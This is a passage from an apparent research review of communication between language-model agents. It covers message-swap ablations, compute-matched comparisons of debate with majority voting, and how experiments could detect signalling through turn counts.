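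In one task, the agents had to follow a chain of facts split between them. In another, one agent knew which of ten slots it needed a code for, and its partner had the table of codes but did not know the slot. The third task used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer.

| Task | No message | Real messages | Messages from another example | One late exchange |
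|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | Not tested |
| Slot and code | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 87.8% |

The receiver's answers depended on the content of the messages. When the researchers changed the sender's fact in the chain task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. Swapping an entry in the table of codes redirected the answer every time.

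Scores on the science questions were 34.0 points higher with the real messages than with messages from another example (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2), but only 8.2 points higher than with no messages. In Zhang and Emu's terms, the total effect of 8.2 is the sum of −25.8 for receiving any message and +34.0 for receiving the right content. The drop from replacing a message therefore shows how strongly the receiver depends on it, and can be much larger than the benefit of sending it.

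The best timing also differed between tasks. The slot task needed two messages in order, because the partner could not look up a code until it knew the slot, so one late exchange was almost useless. On the science questions, one late exchange beat four earlier ones by 7.0 points (interval 4.4 to 9.6). Each agent could work on its own fact first, and Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that exchanging unfinished work interfered with this. The late exchange needed three passes through the models, compared with nine for the four exchanges, so extra computation does not explain its advantage.

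This is evidence that the timing of a message affects how useful it is. Neither agent could use timing to encode what it knew, because the researchers fixed the schedule.

### Extra rounds give extra computation

When language models debate a question over several rounds, each round also gives them another chance to work on it. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) sets out the problem for agents that all start with the same information S. If Y is the right answer and H is everything the agents write, then

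I(Y; H | S) = 0

so the conversation cannot add information about the answer to what S already contains. It can still improve the result, because a real model does not work out everything that follows from S at the first attempt. But the same model might improve just as much by working alone.

A fair comparison needs to give the single model similar resources. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from round 2 onwards each reads the others' messages from the previous round. The debate costs as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

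k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = ½), k is 20. Comparing this debate with a single answer would give the debate twenty times the tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of models and benchmarks. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The improvement over a single answer came from having five attempts, and debating reduced it. Across nine published studies, several agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, they did no better than repeated sampling.

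*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for three agents debating over three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks but had no advantage over a vote on nine independent answers. The exchange did help, since more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but voting was at least as good a use of the compute.

Another control lets an agent revise its own answer over several rounds without seeing other agents' answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model working this way solved 61.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems using 5,396 tokens, while debate solved 58.8% using 18,240 tokens. A Ministral model solved 48.3% by revising alone and 20.7% through debate.

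Most of these tests give every agent the same question, which leaves little for a message to add. Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that an extra turn can be valuable when agents know different things. One agent had a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry mattered. The message budget was 64 tokens. The team was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the table had to send its entries without knowing which one mattered, and in all 100 when the other agent named the entry first.

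When both agents knew from the start which entry mattered, the team scored 100 either way. The benefit therefore came from the content of the question, not from having another turn. Writing the table more compactly also removed the need to ask, because the whole table then fitted into one message.

With 1,024 entries, computation also mattered. The compact table fitted into a larger message budget of 256 tokens, but the model that read it got only 22 of 25 cases right. When Chu and Shen gave the model eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right from the same message.

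### What carries over from small trained agents

Researchers can test whether a message's content affects the score by replacing the message with one from another example. This test works for any kind of agent, even if the researchers cannot read the messages. Using a replacement of similar length and a control with similar computation rules out differences in length and computation as reasons for a change in score.

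But matching the length would also hide a turn-based code. If an agent signalled by how many messages it sent, and the replacement had the same number, the partner would still get the signal. The score would hardly change, and the researcher would attribute the benefit to having any message at all. Bouchacourt and Baroni's Message Effect would also miss such a code. A turn-based code is unlikely in LatentMAS, where the sender works for a fixed number of steps.

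The main difference between the two kinds of agent is that language models already have a language. Continuing or stopping has an initial advantage as a signal over symbols that start out meaningless, but language models that can write to each other have much less reason to signal through turn counts.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Communication*, removed most of this advantage. In their signalling game, one Gemma model had to identify one of four shapes to another using only the letters A, B and C, which had no assigned meanings. They fixed message length at one, two or three letters, so length could not be a signal. When each target was drawn at random, pairs needed 2.67 letters on average to reach 85% accuracy. When the previous target came up again at least 95% of the time, one letter was enough.

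The receiver learned the target after every round, so its memory may have replaced part of the message. Talebirad and colleagues ran each condition only three times per batch and did not isolate the effect of memory. They propose that future experiments count memory, messages and observable actions against a single budget of bits. Such a budget could easily include turn counts.

Language-model agents may also find it easier to count turns than small networks do, since they often reread the whole conversation before replying. It would be hard to prove that the count carried information, because a language model can write hundreds of words of reasoning in an extra turn. Testing for a code by changing the number of turns would require keeping both the messages and the amount of reasoning the same.
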